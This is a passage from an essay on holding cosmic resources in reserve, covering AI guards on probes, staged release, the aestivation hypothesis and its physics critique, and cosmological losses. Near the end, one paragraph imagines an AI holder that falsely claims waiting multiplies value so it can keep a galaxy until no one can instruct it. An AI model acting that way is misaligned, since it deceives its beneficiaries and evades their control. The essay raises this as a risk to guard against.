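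Using several designs would reduce that last danger but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. Going from one design to ten would cut the chance that every guard is flawed from 1% to one in 10²⁰, but raise the chance that some guards are flawed from 1% to nearly 10%. If one unguarded colony could destroy the universe, even a few faulty guards would be too many. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. With about 10²² reachable stars, each guard's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10²².

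The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off. Once settlers have reached every star they can, and the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of contact with each other, a disaster in one galaxy can no longer spread to the rest. Most of the lives in the universe's history might come after that point, and the share would be larger if civilisation first lay dormant for billions of years. But switching off would leave nobody to prevent a colony from creating enormous suffering within its own borders.

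Forethought would not trust any present-day government with such powers, because a government could use the same surveillance to track political dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely limited task, which would provide the guarantee Forethought requires for its support.

The nightwatchman polices settlers, but parts of the proposal could also help create reserves. Under one optional feature, the guards would enforce contracts between people in different systems, so two colonies could agree to leave a star between them alone. Forethought also lists public goods that a tax on colonies might pay for, including setting aside resources for impartial moral purposes.

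Posting the same guard at an empty star would change its job, though the changes described here are inferences from the proposal. Privacy and freedom would no longer be concerns, because nobody would live there. Threats would come from outside, so the guard would need to defend a border, whereas a nightwatchman mainly has to stay stronger than one colony. A mixture of designs would also become more attractive, since a guard that failed would normally lose one empty star rather than the universe.

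The largest change concerns what happens when no instructions arrive. A nightwatchman permits everything except a short list of prohibited acts, so a colony that loses contact with Earth can carry on as before. A guard at a reserve forbids all use until someone authorises it. If contact ends before then, the star burns down unused and the beneficiaries get nothing. Switching itself off would not help them either, because nobody would be nearby to receive the star. The guard would therefore need a default use for the star, such as creating settlers of its own. Its designers would have to choose that default before launch, which is the early decision the reserve was supposed to avoid.

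### Releasing space in stages

The idea of a guard on every probe also appears in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a scenario that describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040, and it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. It lists the space governance plan among its speculative analyses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project kept the plan out of the main text for fear that discussing which type of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

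According to a critic of the scenario, the supplement raises the idea of distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. People would own their shares and could eventually sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The remaining resources would therefore stay under a system of property rights until their scheduled release dates. Astral Codex Ten describes a larger background role for AI, in which superintelligences would solve whichever philosophical problems are solvable and, in consultation with human governments, help plan humanity's future in space.

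Staging combines choosing now with waiting, but under the formula for the value of holding, the combination has no benefit by itself. In the earlier example, nature destroys 1% of the reserve, and the chances of no theft and of faithful release are each 80%. Holding everything is then worth 63. Releasing a tenth now, on a guess that would be worth 50 if applied to the whole reserve, and holding the rest is worth 62.

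Releasing the reserve in stages helps if the early release improves the odds of keeping the rest. Giving impatient parties a tenth might persuade them to leave the remainder alone. If that raised the chance of no theft from 80% to 90%, the plan would be worth 69. But the new owners might instead use their tenth to build fleets and seize the remainder. If the chance of no theft fell to 70%, the plan would be worth only 55. The early settlers might also learn something about how to use a galaxy well, which would be another reason to start with a small share.

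Probably no one could hold the owners to the schedule. *On owning galaxies* argues that property rights always depend on someone's force, and that superintelligence will overturn the powers that now enforce them. A reader of the same essay doubts that the head of an AI company who could become "King of the Lightcone" would settle for being a trillionaire. Such a person would have little reason to allow the second release after receiving a share of the first 10%.

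The critic would instead use the shells described earlier. People would allocate the first 1,000 light years now, and some future competition or civic process would decide on each further 1,000. This leaves far more undecided than the calendar schedule does. The first sphere contains on the order of ten million stars, out of at least 10²¹ within reach, whereas 10% of the reachable universe is about two billion galaxies. No probe can travel more than 1,000 light years in its first thousand years, but by then the calendar schedule would already have distributed 30% of the reachable universe. Nothing from Earth could reach most of that property for millions or billions of years.

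Shells also have a timing problem. A probe at 99% of light speed needs about 1,010 years to travel 1,000 light years, so a decision transmitted from Earth must leave within about ten years of the launch to arrive before the probe. Each further shell extends that window by another ten years. If people on Earth wanted to spend a century deciding on each shell, settlers would have to wait at the boundary, and a nightwatchman or something similar would be needed to make them wait.

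The sharpest dispute about *AI 2040* concerns sales. If owners can sell, people who are rich before superintelligence arrives can buy the galaxies of people who are poor. The critic calls the result a permanent underclass and argues that its members would lose more than luxury, because matter and energy would determine how long a person could live. In the 1990s, Russia distributed shares in state companies to its citizens. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. The critic would therefore ban sales of space shares, loans secured on them and thousand-year leases.

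A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the post that announced the scenario, doubts that the rich could buy up so much. The commenter argues that everyone would receive roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and that there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The figures partly support this. With about 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people, each person would get 2.5 galaxies. World wealth is roughly $60,000 per person, so buyers who spent all of it on all the galaxies could pay only about $24,000 per galaxy. Many people would refuse that price, but the poorest might accept it, because $60,000 for all 2.5 galaxies would transform their lives.

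The same commenter objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender of the scenario replied that its rules would forbid slavery and torture, that live-and-let-live has outperformed wars over religion, and that dogmatic settlers would be unlikely to keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. Another participant in the discussion below *AI 2040 Plan A* answered that AI could prevent beliefs from changing. A believer would only have to tell an obedient AI "keep me faithful to X", and others could do the same to show their loyalty. If that happened, releasing a share to a group would permanently settle how the share is used, even though the group had never finished thinking about it.

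Some participants would rather let AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. People often object that a version of themselves who had thought for a thousand years might want alien things. One suggested remedy is for the AI to act only where many simulated versions of a person agree, and only on what those versions would choose to help the person who exists now. The scenario accepts that, in practice, people should mostly hand such questions over to AIs by that stage, and that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

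### Gathering resources now and deciding later

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described something closer to an AI that holds resources for humans who have not yet decided how to use them. He considered a world in which AIs that do not share human goals control 1% of resources, and humans, with AIs that help them, control the other 99%. The helpful AIs would gather what he calls "flexible influence", which humans can decide later how to use.

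The argument for expecting this to work relies on symmetry. If the humans' 99% is divided among 99 groups, each group starts with as much as the hostile AIs. If each group can also copy whatever strategy the hostile AIs use, no group has a reason to expect less influence than the AIs get, so the humans should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. This assumes that every strategy for gaining influence is equally available to people who have not decided what they want. Christiano lists many ways this assumption could fail, beginning with the difficulty of building AI that is really on its users' side.

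In this proposal, a collection of AIs holds the resources and releases them once the beneficiaries have made their decision. It differs from a reserve only in how much is taken at the start, because the AIs must take as much as their rivals would, which means racing to the stars if their rivals do. A minimal claim would be safe only where a small presence secures a star as firmly as a large one.

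How much these two aims conflict depends on how many resources a race would use. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that six hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, so a helpful AI could match that pace and leave almost everything intact. The conflict would be sharper if a competitor could gain ground by burning whole stars to send faster or more numerous probes. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to do that. If it is feasible, other AIs would have to either lose territory or consume the reserve by burning stars too.

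### Bringing resources home

A government could send machines to extract material and return it to the solar system, so that it would not have to trust distant settlers. The main argument for this is that nobody can govern a colony around another star. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. The government would directly control material that had arrived home, and could store it until people decided what to do with it.

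Transporting matter at high speed takes a lot of energy. Accelerating a kilogram to 10% of light speed takes about 0.5% of its mass-energy, while fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 0.7%. Shipping hydrogen at that speed would therefore use more than two-thirds of the energy it could yield, not counting the energy needed to slow it down. At 1% of light speed, shipping would use less than a hundredth of the yield, but a delivery from ten light years away would take a thousand years, which may be acceptable to people who don't need it sooner.

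The method hardly works for distant galaxies. The volume from which cargo can return is proportional to the cube of its speed, so cargo moving at 1% of light speed could return from at most about a millionth of the reachable universe. The rest would remain open to anyone willing to settle there.

The machines would also need to be able to dismantle a planetary system, and perhaps copy themselves, without ever starting a colony. A government that could guarantee this obedience could probably also guarantee the behaviour of a guard or a group of settlers, and would then have less reason to transport the material home. Extraction also takes more at the start than any other method. It replaces a distant reserve with a stockpile at home, so a beneficiary who later wanted the original planets left as they were would be too late.

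### The proposals compared

In the table, "shells" is the critic's alternative to the *AI 2040* schedule. The last column compares each proposal with an AI that holds empty territory for humans.

| Proposal | Who holds | What they take at the start | Who decides later | What triggers release | Does an AI hold empty territory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection (Ord) | Humanity, by staying away | Nothing | Humanity | Enough confidence about its broad aims | No |
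| Treaty limits (Forethought) | The parties to the treaty | Nothing beyond the solar system | The parties | Broad international consent, or expiry | No |
| One-eighth rule (Elvis and Milligan) | Whoever adopts the rule | Up to one-eighth of the solar system | Nobody named | None | No |
| Nightwatchman (Forethought) | An AI on every probe | Whatever the settlers use within the rules | The settlers; legitimate authorities can amend the rules | None; the guards may switch off once galaxies lose contact | No, it guards settled systems |
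| Staged release (AI Futures Project) | A system of property rights | 10% | The owners of each share | Dates: now, in a century, in a millennium | Possibly, if AIs guard the unreleased shares |
| Shells | Whoever enforces the boundaries | Everything within 1,000 light years | A future competition or civic process | A decision on each shell | Possibly, if AIs guard the boundaries |
| Flexible influence (Christiano) | AIs working for humans | As much as rivals would take | The humans | Their decision | Nearly, but the AIs may have to use the territory to keep up |
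| Bringing resources home | A government in the solar system | Material from other systems | That government | Its decision, once the material arrives | No, machines empty the territory |

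## Dormancy: waiting for a colder universe

In the proposals above, waiting is a drawback that people accept in order to decide better, but under the aestivation hypothesis waiting is itself useful, because a civilisation could get far more out of its resources by sleeping until the universe is colder. The name comes from the way some desert animals aestivate, or sleep through a hot season. Sandberg and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2017 to explain why astronomers see no aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If they are right, leaving stars unused makes them more valuable, even to an owner who already knows what to do with them.

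### Dyson's hibernation

The physicist Freeman Dyson asked in 1979 whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure and not on its material, so life could move into bodies that suit the cold. A creature adapted to half the temperature would live at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, because each thought would take half the energy and the creature would have half as many thoughts per hour. A society that cooled along with the universe could therefore do more and more thinking with each joule.

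Waste heat limits this plan. The heat a creature produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, a creature that stayed awake would warm up again. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which life is awake for a shrinking share of the time and keeps radiating heat while it sleeps.

Suppose that the temperature falls over time as t^(−p), and that the share of time spent awake falls in proportion to the temperature. Then

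total thinking ∝ ∫ t^(−2p) dt, and total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3p) dt.

If p is 3/8, the exponents are −3/4 and −9/8. Total thinking then grows without limit, while total energy use approaches a finite limit. By Dyson's figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours.

By the end of the 1990s, astronomers had evidence that the expansion of space is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that the scheme fails in such a universe. An accelerating universe has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and theory predicts that the horizon fills space with very faint radiation at a constant temperature. Nothing can stay colder than that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only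 a finite number of thoughts. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* likewise concludes that no hibernation strategy can meet Dyson's condition there.

Krauss and Starkman also asked who would wake the sleepers. An alarm clock needs power, and every clock eventually breaks. If it breaks while everyone is asleep, nobody will repair it and the sleep will never end. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson showed that analog computers could save the core of the argument from some of these criticisms, but not if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

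None of this rules out a very long life. Krauss and Starkman allowed for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### What it costs to erase a bit

Sandberg and colleagues dropped the aim of living for ever. They asked when a civilisation with a finite store of energy should spend it in order to compute as much as possible. Their answer rests on Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

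E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A computer can calculate without erasing anything. In principle it can store its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to its starting state, which uses no energy except to set up the input and write the output. But it must erase data to clear memory for new data and to correct errors, which will always occur because cosmic rays and heat flip some bits. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sandberg said that error correction would probably be the largest use of energy in the long run, even if everything else were perfectly reversible.

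The temperature in Landauer's formula is that of whatever absorbs the heat. For Sandberg and colleagues this is the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, which now has a temperature of 2.7 K (degrees above absolute zero). The expansion of space stretches this radiation and cools it. Once the expansion is exponential, the temperature follows

T(t) = T₀ e^(−Ht),

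where H is the long-run expansion rate. Krauss and Starkman estimated that light from distant galaxies will stretch by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. At that rate the background temperature halves about every 12 billion years.

The cooling stops when the background becomes as cold as the horizon radiation, at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. That takes 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years at this rate; Sandberg and colleagues estimate 1.4 trillion. Dividing today's temperature by the final one gives the gain they report, about 10³⁰ times as many erasures per joule. From this they calculate that the mass-energy of the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than burning the entire observable universe would today.

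| When | Background temperature | Least energy to erase a bit | Erasures per joule, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 1 |
| In about 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | About 270 million |
| In about 1.4 trillion years | 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | About 10³⁰ |

The final temperature also determines when a dormant civilization should wake. If the universe kept cooling forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and no civilization would ever use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Once the temperature levels off, there is no benefit to waiting longer.

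Quantum tunnelling may be a reason to wake much earlier. Both heat and tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, can corrupt stored bits. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, tunnelling becomes the limiting factor, and colder surroundings no longer reduce errors. The cosmic background radiation will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years.

A working civilisation also heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues imagine one that fills a sphere with a radius of about 160 million light years, the size of a supercluster of galaxies. If it ran on a single watt in total, its temperature would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, or ten billion billion times the final background temperature. To stay near that background temperature, it would have to run on roughly 10⁻⁷⁵ watts and pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. At 10⁻⁸ K it could use 10¹⁰ watts.

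They consider the 10⁻⁸ K version more realistic. In that version, the ordinary matter of a supercluster would allow 10⁹³ erasures, compared with 10¹¹⁵ in the extreme version and, by the same arithmetic, about 10⁸⁵ at today's temperature. The more realistic gain is therefore about 270 million-fold rather than 10³⁰-fold. Even so, the Earth's mass-energy would still allow as many erasures as that of 800 Suns would today.

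### Who would sleep

As an explanation for the missing aliens, the hypothesis needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can expand over large volumes and gain power over what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can keep control of their volume against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations aestivate.
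6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

Sandberg and colleagues consider early civilisations and wide expansion likely. If either assumption is false, that alone explains why nobody is here. They find coordination and defence hard to judge. Coordination matters because a few impatient members of a civilisation could start early and use the resources the others are saving, so the paper mostly treats each civilisation as a singleton.

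The paper argues that a mature civilisation could wait 270 billion years by pausing its own minds. If its members run as software or can hibernate safely, the wait would feel like an instant, and they would wake up vastly wealthier. They would miss little in the meantime, having mostly "seen it all" in the present universe. A civilisation that had not yet dealt with its own extinction risks would have good reason not to sleep, because it might never wake.

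Astronomers can partly test the assumption that sleepers would be invisible. Sleepers who wanted to keep as much matter as possible within reach would have to move galaxies together before the expansion of the universe separates them. Astronomers would notice that, and they have not seen it. Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers nearby either care only about their own region or don't mind if parts of their civilization lose contact with each other. The hypothesis is still possible, but sleepers like these would not move galaxies together, which removes some of the evidence that could have confirmed it.

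Before going dormant, the sleepers expand quickly enough to forestall later civilisations, then post the guards described earlier. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Sandberg, adds that humans might not notice such guards until breaking the rules.

The assumption that some civilisations choose to sleep depends almost entirely on whether physics lets them get more computation from each joule by waiting. If it does not, few would choose to sleep.

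### One bit for one bit

Charles Bennett, who pioneered reversible computing, Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the hypothesis rests on mistaken physics. They accept Landauer's limit but object to the assumption that a computer's waste entropy has to go into the cosmic background.

On their account, erasure uses up negentropy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whatever the universe's background temperature. The present universe is full of things that are out of balance with each other, such as hot stars and cold rock, and each such difference can absorb entropy from a computer's memory.

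Take two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and suppose that warming either of them by one degree takes 1,000 joules. (The numbers are an original illustration.) An ideal heat engine between them turns part of the heat flow into work. The work drives a machine that clears random bits from a memory, and the entropy from those bits ends up in the cold block. This can continue until both blocks are at 250 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by

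1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin,

which is enough to erase about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the cosmic background appears nowhere in the calculation, so the owner would gain nothing by waiting for it to fall.

Landauer's formula still holds at every step. The engine uses kT ln 2 of energy to erase each bit, where T is the current temperature of the cold block. But the heat stays in the block, where the owner can use it again when something colder becomes available.

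To find out where the original argument went wrong, Bennett and colleagues built a model in which it would be right. The model has four parts:

- a memory tape that gradually fills with random bits as errors occur;
- a store that can deliver a great deal of work but can absorb almost no entropy;
- an infinite bath of heat, whose temperature falls on a fixed schedule and which represents the cosmic background;
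- a machine that uses work from the store to move entropy from the tape to the bath.

Clearing N random bits removes an entropy of Nk ln 2 from the tape. The second law of thermodynamics requires that entropy to go somewhere, and in this model only the bath can take it. The bath must then receive heat equal to its temperature T times the added entropy, or NkT ln 2, which the store must supply as work. If T halves, the same store can clear twice as many bits, so in this model it is better to stay dormant until the bath cools.

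The weak point of the argument is the kind of energy store it assumes. Bennett and colleagues argue that a civilisation would have much more than stores of this peculiar kind, since ordinary matter can absorb enormous amounts of entropy. They say the original paper treats all of a reservoir's energy as available for work, when only the free energy is. Sandberg confirmed that their summary of the argument was fair, though they caution that this doesn't mean he or his co-authors endorse the model.

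### Greedy and patient strategies

Waiting begins to matter once a civilisation has used up all the internal differences in its matter, so that everything it owns has the same temperature. The only remaining difference is between that matter and the sky. Let the matter have a temperature T_R and a constant heat capacity C, meaning that it gives up C joules for each degree it cools. An ideal engine that takes a little heat dQ from it and rejects the waste to a bath at temperature T produces work

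dW = dQ (1 − T/T_R).

Adding this up while the matter cools from T_R to T gives the total work:

W = CT (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

Each erasure into the bath costs kT ln 2, so the number of bits that the civilisation can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

If the matter starts at 300 K, a bath at 3 K gives a temperature ratio of 100, and the second bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4. A bath at 0.03 K gives a ratio of 10,000 and a bracket of about 9,990. One unit in the table is C / (k ln 2) bits.

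| Strategy as the bath cools from 3 K to 0.03 K | Units erased |
|---|---|
| Greedy: erase at 3 K, then exploit every tiny further drop at once | 94.4 |
| Erase at 3 K, then again each time the bath temperature has halved | About 96 |
| Erase at 3 K, then only once more, at 0.03 K | 189 |
| Patient: do nothing until the bath reaches 0.03 K | 9,990 |

The greedy civilisation gets almost nothing after its first round. When the bath cools by a small amount ΔT, a round yields about ½(ΔT/T)² units. Making the cooling steps ten times smaller gives ten times as many rounds, but each yields a hundredth as much, so the total approaches zero as the steps shrink.

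The patient civilisation erases 106 times as many bits, although it extracts only 6% more work from its matter. Nearly all the advantage comes from the energy needed to erase a bit, which has fallen by a factor of 100. A civilisation could therefore run its engine today, store the work and postpone only the erasures. With perfect storage, it would get about 9,440 units, or 94% of the patient civilisation's total.

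Bennett and colleagues agree that a colder sky can help, but they argue that a civilisation with access to more matter could put off even this reason for waiting. It could build an insulated box containing only background radiation and use it as a new place to put entropy. Because the civilisation controls the radiation in the box, it loses nothing to the open sky.

Ordinary dead matter can also absorb the entropy. Suppose the owner of the 300 K matter finds some rock at 3 K, the same temperature as the sky, with ten times the heat capacity. The rock has no value as a source of power, but an ideal engine running between the two until both reach 30 K can erase 20.7 units. If the owner then waits until the sky is at 0.03 K, the combined matter yields another 10,913. The total is 10,934, the same as if the owner had left both untouched until then. This extension of the example shows why erasing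 early can leave the total unchanged. Hanson makes the point more plainly in Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, where he says that a civilisation can use the negentropy it already has "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

On this analysis, waiting pays only when two conditions hold:

1. The civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop any process, inside the matter or between the matter and the sky, that would waste negentropy.
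2. It has fully exploited that matter, so that no useful differences remain inside it.

The universe today does not meet these conditions, which apply to other activities as well as to computing. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that wants to arrange galaxies as works of art and loses energy to friction rather than to computing errors.

A separate reason to compute slowly is that running a computer at a finite speed creates something like friction, and each step produces less entropy the longer it takes. An owner short of negentropy would therefore run its machines slowly. But Overcoming Bias points out that this is a reason to start soon, to have more time.

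### How far the objection reaches

The critics' argument works only if a civilisation keeps its waste heat. If it computes today and lets the heat escape into a 3 K sky, it loses the gain a colder sky would have given it. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that some heat always leaks, so in practice erasures are permanent and happen at a bad temperature. The reply was that the paper uses "reversible" in its technical sense, and the reader admitted misunderstanding which resource was scarce. That settled the question of principle, but Bennett and colleagues leave open how well anyone could insulate matter for so long.

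They list other gaps too. Their model has an infinite bath, whereas a finite region contains a finite number of photons, and as the background thins out, heat will pass to it ever more slowly. They also ignore the size of atoms and treat heat capacity as constant, although real solids hold very little heat near absolute zero. They allow that a finite bath might make both sides' arguments moot, and any of these simplifications could change the answer in the far future. The simplifications matter much less now, when there are plenty of temperature differences to use and the case for being active is correspondingly strong.

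Even if that objection fails, black holes remain a problem, as another reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out. Large black holes are extremely cold. By the standard formula, one with a billion times the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. Sandberg and colleagues mention such holes as possible heat sinks and calculate that they will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years. By their own accounting, an owner who could send waste heat into such a hole would do far better today than by waiting for a background of 10⁻⁸ K. Nobody has shown how to deliver heat at so low a temperature, and few stars are near a hole that size.

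Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not seem to have published a reply to Bennett, Hanson and Riedel. In an interview on Clearer Thinking, Sandberg defended Landauer's limit against people who think they can beat it, arguing that they overlook some of the energy use elsewhere in the laboratory. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel derive the limit themselves, so this defence does not answer their objection.

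Recent work treats the question as disputed and looks for civilisations that are awake. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, proposes searching for computers in the cold outskirts of planetary systems. At 10 K, a machine near Landauer's limit could erase 30 times as many bits per joule as at 300 K, and a civilisation can reach 10 K by moving away from its star. Around a star like the Sun, the temperature falls to 12 K at 550 times the Earth's distance. This gain is far smaller than the factor of 270 million from waiting, but it is available now. By the critics' standard it is also wasteful, because these computers would radiate their heat into the open sky.

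Cold machines have to be large because cold surfaces radiate poorly. By Garrett's figures, shedding one watt takes about a thousandth of a square metre of radiator at 300 K, but 425 square metres at 12 K. The 10¹⁰-watt guard considered earlier would need about ten square kilometres of radiator at room temperature and more than four million at 12 K, roughly the area of the European Union. A guard that saves energy by running cold would therefore be a much bigger target.

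Garrett also observes that sleepers need machinery that monitors, maintains and computes now, so even a universe full of them would not be completely quiet. Ivliev (2026) goes further in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, arguing that a civilisation with autonomous industry in space could send a ten-kilogram probe to every nearby star using almost none of its resources. Efficient computing, in Ivliev's view, is no reason to stay at home. If an old civilisation with such industry had existed within reach, we should expect to find some of its small machines in or near the solar system. The argument also counts against sleepers, because they would have left guards. It is not decisive, since nobody has searched the solar system thoroughly for small, inactive objects.

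### What this means for reserves

Aestivators save resources for their own use. They already know that they want computation, and they wait because they expect the same resources to yield more of it in a colder universe. People who hold a reserve postpone the decision about what it is for, possibly on behalf of somebody else. The two reasons for waiting overlap in one passage of the aestivation paper, where Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation unsure of its values might hedge, especially if it cannot change its plan after the expansion has begun.

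In the earlier example, the right use of a reserve is worth 100, the wrong use is worth nothing, and a guess is worth 50. If value is proportional to erasures and waiting multiplies them by 270 million, holding the reserve beats spending it now whenever the product of (1 − d), s and f exceeds one in 540 million. Even a one-in-a-million chance of getting the reserve back from the AI would be enough. But somebody could also guess at a purpose today, then sleep and get the same multiplier. Leaving the purpose open would then be only twice as good as guessing, provided the chances of loss were the same. A colder universe is therefore a reason to delay spending but not a reason to reflect, although reflecting during the delay would sacrifice little because nobody would be using the stars in the meantime.

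If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, the multiplier disappears for anyone who can keep waste heat from escaping, and the threshold goes back to one half. The case for a reserve then depends on the value of a better decision, and the reserve needs a trustworthy holder. It seems safer to plan on this basis than to assume an enormous multiplier, which would make almost any risk of theft or betrayal seem acceptable on the strength of a disputed argument about machines that nobody has built.

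The multiplier also doesn't help some possible beneficiaries. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario fails if energy can be turned into value without computation. People with bodies like ours, for example, each give off 100 watts or more of heat at about 310 K, however cold the sky is. An AI that slept for 270 billion years would have decided against any beneficiaries who wanted warm planets around stars that still shine.

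Neither side of the dispute describes a minimal claim. The sleepers take control of a large volume before they rest, so they claim an enormous amount even though their footprint is small. The critics' argument removes most of the reason to rest and gives a reason to take more. In the example with the rock, 3 K matter with the same heat capacity as the owner's allows 3.2 units of immediate erasure, ten times as much allows 20.7, and a hundred times as much allows 64.4. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling sky is an additional incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, including the parts that are "thermalized and inert". A holder therefore can't assume that rivals will ignore dead rock and burnt-out stars, and may need to guard any that are part of its reserve.

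The dispute also affects how to measure a reserve. After the two metal blocks reach 250 K, they still contain all their original mass and energy, but on their own they cannot erase another bit. An inspector who measured only a reserve's mass or energy could therefore miss the loss of nearly all its usefulness. The better measure is negentropy, which falls when a star shines into empty space (the subject of the next section) or when somebody secretly runs computers on the temperature difference between hot and cold matter. Bennett and colleagues speculate that a powerful civilisation might store mass as dark matter, which barely interacts with anything and would keep its negentropy until someone converted it back.

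An AI that did not want to give up a galaxy could also use the cold-universe argument as an excuse. It could tell the beneficiaries that the galaxy will be worth 270 million times as much if they wait, and by the date it named, there might be nobody left who could give it instructions. The beneficiaries could answer that they can start using the galaxy now and store the waste heat until the universe is colder. They could also ask the AI to show that it had met both conditions for profitable waiting, which no holder of a mostly untouched galaxy could do.

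## What an unused reserve loses over time

A reserve shrinks even if nobody touches it. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, and within each galaxy stars burn their hydrogen and some of the gas escapes. These losses make up d, the share that nature destroys, in the formula for the value of holding. They range from negligible to nearly total depending on the length of the wait, so anyone planning a reserve has to estimate how long it must last.

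### Galaxies that slip out of reach

The reachable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. A reflection lasting ten thousand years would therefore lose 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies, which is 30,000 to 40,000 out of 20 billion. A million years would lose 0.02%. After a billion years the radius would be about 15.5 billion light years, and the loss would be

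1 − (15.5 / 16.5)³ ≈ 17%,

which Ord gives as roughly 20%. After ten billion years it would be about 80%.

A delay of ten thousand years would lose 30,000 galaxies, but small improvements in the plan can make up for this. Using that time to think would offset the loss if it improved what people did with each remaining galaxy by one part in 500,000, or if it made the probes faster by an equally small amount.

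Travel takes much longer than any of these reflections. Even at light speed, reaching 90% of the reachable galaxies would take 60 billion years. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so most of the Sun-like stars now shining in distant galaxies will have burnt out before anything from Earth arrives, however soon it leaves. Probes would still find many small stars burning and new stars forming.

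The yearly loss applies to a humanity that stays at home. Once a guard has reached a galaxy, expansion can't take the galaxy away from it, but does end the beneficiaries' ability to go there or send instructions. Launching guards early therefore saves matter but relies more heavily on the guards, which lowers f, the chance of a faithful release, instead of raising d.

### When clusters become islands

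Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together against the expansion. Sandberg and colleagues quote a rule for which ones: an object with a mass of M Suns keeps what lies within r megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years) if

M / 10¹² > 3r³.

A group of three trillion solar masses can hold on to matter within one megaparsec, and holding matter twice as far away takes eight times the mass. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies. Everything outside the Local Group will eventually recede too fast for anyone inside it to reach. Estimates of when this will happen range from 100 billion to 175 billion years, and Ord's own is 150 billion. Sandberg and colleagues estimate 120 billion years for typical clusters. Slower spacecraft would have to leave earlier, within about 80 billion years if they are limited to 2% of light speed.

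Isolation leaves the matter inside a cluster intact, but no central authority could then release several clusters under a common plan. How bad this is depends on what the beneficiaries want. Isolated clusters serve them as well as connected ones if they value happy lives wherever they occur. But if they want one civilisation that shares all its knowledge, matter outside their own cluster becomes worthless to them.

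These dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, which is now in some doubt. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combined measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument's sky survey with data on the cosmic background radiation and exploding stars. It found a preference for changing dark energy at 3.2 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 700 tries. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) found that a merged catalogue of exploding stars fits constant dark energy on its own, but that the preference for change persists once other data are added. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another large survey don't quite fit the standard model either. However, *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) found that the background radiation and galaxy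 surveys give no evidence of changing dark energy if the universe was more opaque to that radiation than cosmologists usually infer.

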